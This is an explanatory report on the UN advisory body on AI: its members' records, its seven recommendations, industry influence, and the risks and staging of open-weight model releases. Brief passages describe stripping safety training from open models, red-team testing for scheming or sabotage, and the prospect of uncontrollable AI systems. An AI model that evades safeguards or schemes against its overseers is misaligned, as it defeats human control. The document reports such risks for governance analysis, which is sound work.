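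When he joined the UN body, Kitano brought up the project in a statement that OIST published. He said that AI scientists working "in a highly autonomous manner" would fundamentally change science and that the world was entering a new industrial revolution. He added that proper development and governance of such technologies would be crucial, but he did not name a particular danger or say what kind of governance an AI scientist would need.

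The question matters because frontier developers, including Microsoft, now treat some of the abilities in Kitano's goal as warning signs. A system that finds new biology without supervision might be able to help someone make a weapon, even if nobody intended it to. A supporter could reasonably reply that a laboratory can restrict which experiments its robots perform, and that faster research would also produce vaccines and treatments, but it would be wrong to attribute these replies to Kitano.

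Sony's rules on AI are more detailed, though they are the company's and not Kitano's. Its AI Ethics Guidelines, adopted in 2018, cover matters such as privacy, fairness, transparency and the trustworthiness of products. An internal committee oversees them, and since 2021 Sony has checked products that use AI against them during development. The guidelines suit a maker of cameras, image sensors, games and robots. Both they and Sony's best-known research in this area deal with concerns far removed from extinction and runaway AI. In that research, published in 2025, Sony released a collection of more than 10,000 photographs, taken with the subjects' consent, for measuring whether image systems treat some groups of people worse than others.

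Kitano also served on Japan's AI Strategy Council, as did Arisa Ema, a University of Tokyo researcher and fellow member of the UN body. When he joined the UN body, he was also chairing a national network for AI research and development. In May 2023, the month the council began work, it listed risks including leaks of confidential data, easier crime, disinformation, cyberattacks, copyright infringement and unemployment. In February 2025, the council and a related study group recommended relying mainly on existing laws and voluntary action by companies. Japan's parliament passed an AI law along those lines three months later, with no fines for developers. Kitano was one of several council members, so the recommendation does not show what he himself preferred.

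### Rajani's work on open models

Rajani's public record is mostly research, and little of it deals with law. She worked on alignment at Hugging Face, and in February 2023 she and two colleagues published an introduction to red-teaming language models. They warned that a model can learn to be harmless by avoiding questions, which makes it less useful. Because thorough testing takes many people and a lot of computing power, they wanted organisations to share their methods and data.

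The day before the UN body's launch, she and her colleagues at Hugging Face published a paper on Zephyr, a small open model. They wanted to know if a developer could train a model to follow people's intentions without paying people to rate its answers. They worked in three steps:

1. They took Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, and trained it on about 200,000 conversations that another AI system had written.
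2. They used a second set of data, in which several models had answered the same questions and GPT-4 had scored the answers.
3. They trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring answers.

The last step took only a few hours of computing. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a conversation test in which GPT-4 marks answers out of ten. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, ten times its size, scored 6.86. GPT-4 had also scored the answers used in Zephyr's training, so its marks may have been biased towards Zephyr.

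The researchers said they had worked on helpfulness and had not dealt with safety, such as whether Zephyr would give harmful or illegal advice, so "alignment" here did not cover safety. Zephyr made a useful technique cheap for universities and small companies. The technique works the same way whichever answers the developer rewards, so it is just as cheap for someone with bad aims.

Rajani's company, Collinear AI, has since published tests of how easily AI systems go wrong. In one, from 2025, its researchers and colleagues at Stanford and the software company ServiceNow added short, irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems and gave them to models that reason step by step. Wrong answers became at least three times as likely. In another test the same year, Collinear simulated impatient, sceptical or incoherent customers, and AI agents performed 2% to 30% worse. Developers have since replaced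 most of these models, so the figures are dated, but the tests are good evidence that average scores on tidy questions overstate reliability. Collinear also sells services for testing and improving AI, so it has a reason to publicise such weaknesses.

This evidence does not show whether Rajani would support licensing or how likely she thinks a catastrophe is. Her former employer campaigns for open AI, and her own company serves businesses that want to use open models. These facts establish a commercial interest in openness, but not her opinion of any law.

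### Do open weights make AI safer?

Supporters of open models say that outsiders can examine them properly. A researcher who can use a model only through a company's website sees only its answers, while one who has the weights can study what happens inside it. Thinking Machines gives an example in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published at the end of July 2026. Largely because they could work on open models directly, researchers learned how shallow a model's training to refuse harmful requests can be. Openness also helps defenders, such as the team that won a US government contest in automated cyber-defence, which had adapted a model to find and repair software faults. The company also argues that without strong open models, knowledge of how to train AI would be concentrated in a few laboratories, which is close to Murati's complaint to Chang.

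The main objection to releasing a model's weights is that nobody can recall them. A company that finds a danger in a hosted model can block users, add safeguards or switch it off. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can do none of this, and users can strip out its safety training. Thinking Machines accepts the objection, calls release "irreversible" and says releasing weights indiscriminately would be unsafe. To show what is at stake, it cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that by April 2026 had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

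The company tested Inkling in three ways before releasing it. Its own staff checked for dangerous knowledge and skills, including in weapons and hacking. Four outside organisations then tested the model: Scale AI for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research for signs of scheming or sabotage. Finally, the company trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests and measured what they could do. This last test is the most relevant to an open model, because it measures the risk once someone has removed the safeguards. Even then, Inkling was no more dangerous than open models already available, and the company concluded that its release was unlikely to add material risk.

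That standard is sensible for a single release, since an attacker without access to Inkling could have downloaded a similar model. It is weaker as a rule for a whole industry, because if every developer compares its model with the most dangerous one already released, each small increase in danger can pass the test while the total grows. Thinking Machines says that such a comparison is not sufficient by itself and that its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier.

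For stronger models, it proposes widening access in stages. A developer would first let a limited group use the model under monitoring, then let approved users adapt it on the developer's computers, and release the weights only if the evidence supported doing so. The staged release would give defenders time to repair their systems. The company is also studying whether developers can leave dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, so that users would have less to unlock. Early results elsewhere are promising, but a capable model might infer the missing facts.

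Staged access preserves many of the research benefits while still allowing mistakes to be undone. But the developer decides who counts as an approved researcher, which brings back some of the concentration that open models are supposed to prevent. Thinking Machines also sells the middle stage as a service called Tinker. The company has not yet decided what evidence should move a model to the next stage, or what finding should stop a release.

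## What did the body recommend, and how far did its industry members shape it?

The advisory body made seven recommendations in September 2024. Most were ways for countries to share knowledge, money and computing power, and none would oblige a company to do anything. Governments have since created a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue much like the ones it proposed. The published text does not show who argued for what. The industry members' influence may explain the lack of binding rules, but governments did not much want a powerful new agency either.

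### The seven recommendations

The body published its interim report on 21 December 2023, eight weeks after it began work. The report centred on seven functions that international institutions might perform, such as scanning for new risks, according to the United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023). The members then consulted more than 2,000 people, according to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024).

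They also looked at seven AI agreements and initiatives outside the UN, including those of the G7 and the Council of Europe. Seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. The members wanted arrangements open to every country, and in the United Nations final report they recommended these:

1. An international scientific panel would report every year on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, and issue extra reports when new risks emerged.
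2. A policy dialogue would meet twice a year at the UN, where governments could compare their rules and voluntarily share serious AI incidents. Technology companies and campaigners would contribute to part of each session.
3. An AI standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and technical standards and look for gaps. Technology companies would sit on it beside standards organisations, campaigners and members of the scientific panel.
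4. A capacity development network would link training centres around the world and give researchers and officials access to expertise, computing power and data.
5. A global fund for AI would help pay for computing, data and models in countries that cannot afford them. The body put the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donations in kind from companies.
6. A global AI data framework would set common principles for the data that developers use in training. It would also encourage data trusts, in which trustees control access to people's data on terms the owners set.
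7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would support the other six and advise the Secretary-General.

Under the recommendations, companies would mostly advise, take part and donate. The fund raises the clearest commercial question, because Google and Microsoft sell cloud computing and could win customers by donating computing time. The body wanted independent oversight of the fund, with a board that included governments, philanthropists, campaigners and UN agencies as well as companies.

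### Frontier risk and the expert survey

The members, who included executives of Google and OpenAI, wrote that nobody understands AI's inner workings "enough to fully control its outputs or predict its evolution", and that the people who build and deploy such systems are not held accountable for them. The body used these points to argue for international governance in general, but did not propose limits on frontier models. It chose to concentrate on near-term opportunities and risks.

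Extinction comes up only briefly. The members wrote that during their consultations they had spoken with people who feared division, unemployment "and even extinction", and a footnote there cites the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. It is odd that they attributed this fear to the people they consulted, since Manyika and other members had signed that statement.

The body's main evidence on risk was a survey that Gill's office ran from 13 to 25 May 2024. The office invited experts from its own contacts and the members' networks, and 348 people from 68 countries replied. About half were academics and roughly three in ten worked in the private sector. On a scale from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned), they rated how worried they were that harm from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. They did this for AI as a whole and for 14 kinds of harm.

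Overall, 71% of respondents were concerned or very concerned. The most common worry was damage to the reliability of information, for example through disinformation, at 78%. Governments' use of AI in war came next at 75%, followed by inequality from unequal control of the technology at 74% and malicious use by criminals or terrorists at 72%. Fewer than half were concerned or very concerned about AI systems acting in ways nobody intended, a category that included loss of human control. The average score for that category was 2.95 among respondents from the UN's Western group of countries and 3.28 among everyone else.

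These figures are good evidence of what a well-connected group of experts worried about in 2024, but weak evidence about frontier risk. The sample was not random, and the questions covered only the 18 months to November 2025, so someone who expected dangerous autonomous systems in five years could truthfully have answered "not concerned". The 127 respondents who had trained or developed AI were slightly less worried than the rest about most of the harms, which could reflect better knowledge, professional loyalty or both.

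### Why the body did not ask for an agency

The body discussed at length whether to recommend an international agency, which its terms of reference allowed for, and decided against it for the time being. The members wrote that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had shown little interest in "an expensive new organization". People they consulted had also pointed out that countries would first need to agree on treaty obligations for such an agency to enforce.

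The members also doubted the usual comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear technology depends on particular materials and facilities, many of them under state control, and a weapons programme is expensive and hard to hide. AI has far more uses, companies as well as states hold its strongest capabilities, and turning it into a weapon may not be expensive or hard to hide.

Artigas defended the decision at a conference in New York that November, saying that many groups, treaties and guidelines already shaped how UN members should approach AI, according to Fortune (2024).

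The body listed developments that might justify creating an agency later, including the prospect of uncontrollable systems and of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state. It also conceded that waiting for a threat to emerge might mean responding too late. In the meantime, the scientific panel would watch for such developments, and governments would share information about incidents through the dialogue.

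The plan's weakness is that none of the seven recommendations would require the developer of an uncontrollable system to tell the panel about it, though the developer would probably be the first to know. Even governments would report incidents only if they chose to.

### Who wrote the final report?

Manyika and Artigas co-chaired the body, but other people contributed at least as much to the text. Ian Bremmer and Marietje Schaake, a technology policy specialist at Stanford University, were its rapporteurs, who usually take charge of a committee's written report. The body held more than 40 working-group meetings, according to UN slides, and three meetings in person.

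Manyika's public role was partly ceremonial. He and Kitano joined Guterres at a press encounter in Davos in January 2024 (United Nations, *Secretary-General's joint press encounter with members of the UN High-level Advisory Body*). The three speakers who briefed journalists on the body's recommendations that August were Artigas, a Saudi legislator and a Senegalese lecturer (UN Geneva, *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology*, 2024).

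A week after the final report, Manyika and Artigas were among 21 people who signed the Manhattan Declaration, a ten-point statement on a shared scientific understanding of AI (GZERO Media reported the signing). The declaration had much the same aim as the scientific panel the body recommended, so Manyika probably had reasons to support the panel beyond his role as co-chair.

The footnotes show that the body also drew on some work from industry. For the economic benefits of AI, it cited an article by Manyika and the economist Michael Spence. The body's examples of AI in science rely partly on work from Google DeepMind, including AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A chart on open and closed models comes from a researcher at Hugging Face. None of this shows much influence, since almost any group would have mentioned AlphaFold, and the body cited plenty of work from universities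 and UN agencies on the same pages.

Matching phrases are even less reliable evidence of industry influence, because the wording is common. The members wrote that AI was "too important" to leave to market forces and a patchwork of government action, which resembles Google's slogan about AI being too important not to regulate. Gill used a similar phrase at the UN's Geneva meeting in 2026, saying AI was "too consequential to be shaped by a few", as quoted in Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

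Because the members adopted the text by "majority consensus", any given passage might be Crampton's idea, a compromise she accepted or something she opposed. The body rarely mentioned its own disagreements. It once attributed a worry about highly personalised AI to "some Advisory Body members" without naming them. In its conclusion, it said it had hesitated between what seemed feasible and "lofty ambition", and had resolved to do both. The recommendations are mostly on the feasible side.

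### Harsh words and no duties

Several passages are uncomfortable for large technology companies. The members wrote that the "concentration of decision-making in the AI technology sector cannot be justified" and that AI "cannot be left to the whims of markets alone". They compared the market in training data to a "wild west" and accused companies of "open-washing", or presenting AI as more open than it is. They warned that financial interests might distort AI research as it moved from universities into companies.

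An assessment in Tech Policy Press called criticism of concentrated power a persistent theme at the start of the interim report. The criticism was still in the final report nine months later, so if industry members tried to remove it, they did not succeed.

The industry members may still have had influence, because general criticism requires little of a company. Google, for example, can endorse a statement about fairness without changing the models it releases. A duty to test models, report accidents or accept inspections would require far more, and the body recommended no such duty. It came closest in short summaries of particular topics, where it called for binding commitments on deepfakes and "binding norms" for developers, but it included neither in a recommendation.

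The result was also closer to what companies had asked for. During the consultations, private firms often stressed the use of existing regulatory frameworks, while some international and campaigning organisations wanted a new entity with "muscle and teeth". But governments shared the firms' preference, and the body had good reason to listen to governments because it hoped to see its proposals adopted within a year. The recommendations would look the same whether industry or governments had shaped them. Drafts or minutes might show which did, if the UN released them.

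The five companies also wanted different things. Microsoft and Google had already disagreed in public about whether to create an AI agency. The body said its recommendations were meant to make a future of many small and medium-sized models more likely than one of ever-larger models from a few corporations. That future would suit Hugging Face well but not OpenAI. Even if all five members had tried, they would have found it hard to write a single industry position into the text.

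### Criticism of the company seats

The press noticed the company seats immediately, and Gizmodo's *UN Asks Google, Microsoft to Help It Figure Out How Risky AI* led with them. The objection to these seats is that people whose employers profit from AI should not help decide how dangerous it is or what governments should do about it.

The members wrote that AI governance should engage interested groups "without being captured by them", and asked how to involve companies "without undermining the public interest". They did not discuss whether the body's own membership met these standards.

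The best argument for the industry seats is that the body needed people who knew how frontier models are built. Few professors or ministers could have explained what testing such a model involves as well as Murati could. Agreement from company executives might also make companies more likely to cooperate later.

But a committee can question experts without making them members. The body held 18 specialist sessions with more than 500 participants, and it lists a visit to Silicon Valley among its consultations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that the scientific panel's experts have no direct ties to industry or government, and that industry have an advisory role. This separation is better for a group that assesses risk, because companies can still supply facts without helping to write the conclusions. The drawback is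 that many people with recent experience of frontier models could not join.

### What governments adopted

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact by consensus on 22 September 2024, three days after the final report was published. The OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025) credits the body's recommendations with helping to inspire it. Three days is too short to rewrite an international agreement, so any influence must have come mostly before then, through the interim report and the members' regular briefings to governments.

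The Compact included a commitment to hold a dialogue on AI governance. In August 2025, the General Assembly adopted a resolution by consensus that set up both the Global Dialogue and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The body had suggested a panel of 30 to 50 members and a dialogue that met twice a year. The Scientific Panel has 40 members, and the Dialogue meets once a year.

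Governments did not adopt the Oxford proposal to exclude people with ties to industry. Company employees can serve on the Panel, but they must follow disclosure rules that HLAB-AI's published terms did not include.

The Panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Ressa told governments that they had created the world's "first standing independent scientific body on AI", according to a UN transcript. The Panel's members wrote its preliminary report in three months and presented it in July 2026, warning that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026)).

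Critics suspected this panel of serving industry too. The Manushya Foundation, a human-rights group, called a report by 40 panel members "toothless" and said it had almost seemed like the work of a big consultancy. A writer in Tech Policy Press argued that Bengio's warnings about existential risk work as "free advertising" for AI companies, because they make the products sound powerful and draw attention away from the people who build them. This argument has some merit, but a warning can help a company and still be true. HLAB-AI could face the opposite complaint, that it spared the developers of frontier models by saying so little about extinction. Whether a statement helps the industry is therefore weak evidence of whether the industry was behind it.

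The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people and over 60 ministers attended, while the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives higher figures of around 4,000 people and more than 170 countries. Even if only 163 countries attended, they must have included more than 80 of the 118 that had been outside all seven earlier initiatives, so the body got much of what it wanted on representation.

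The outcome was a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They described four areas of "emerging convergence", as the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI has great promise, but countries need the capacity to use and govern it as well as access to it.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit.
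- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Nobody had to do anything differently as a result. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) observes that governments and companies still disagree about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) is more hopeful and calls the Dialogue a rare opportunity as other routes to international cooperation narrow. Delegates will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 and will have the Panel's next annual report to discuss.
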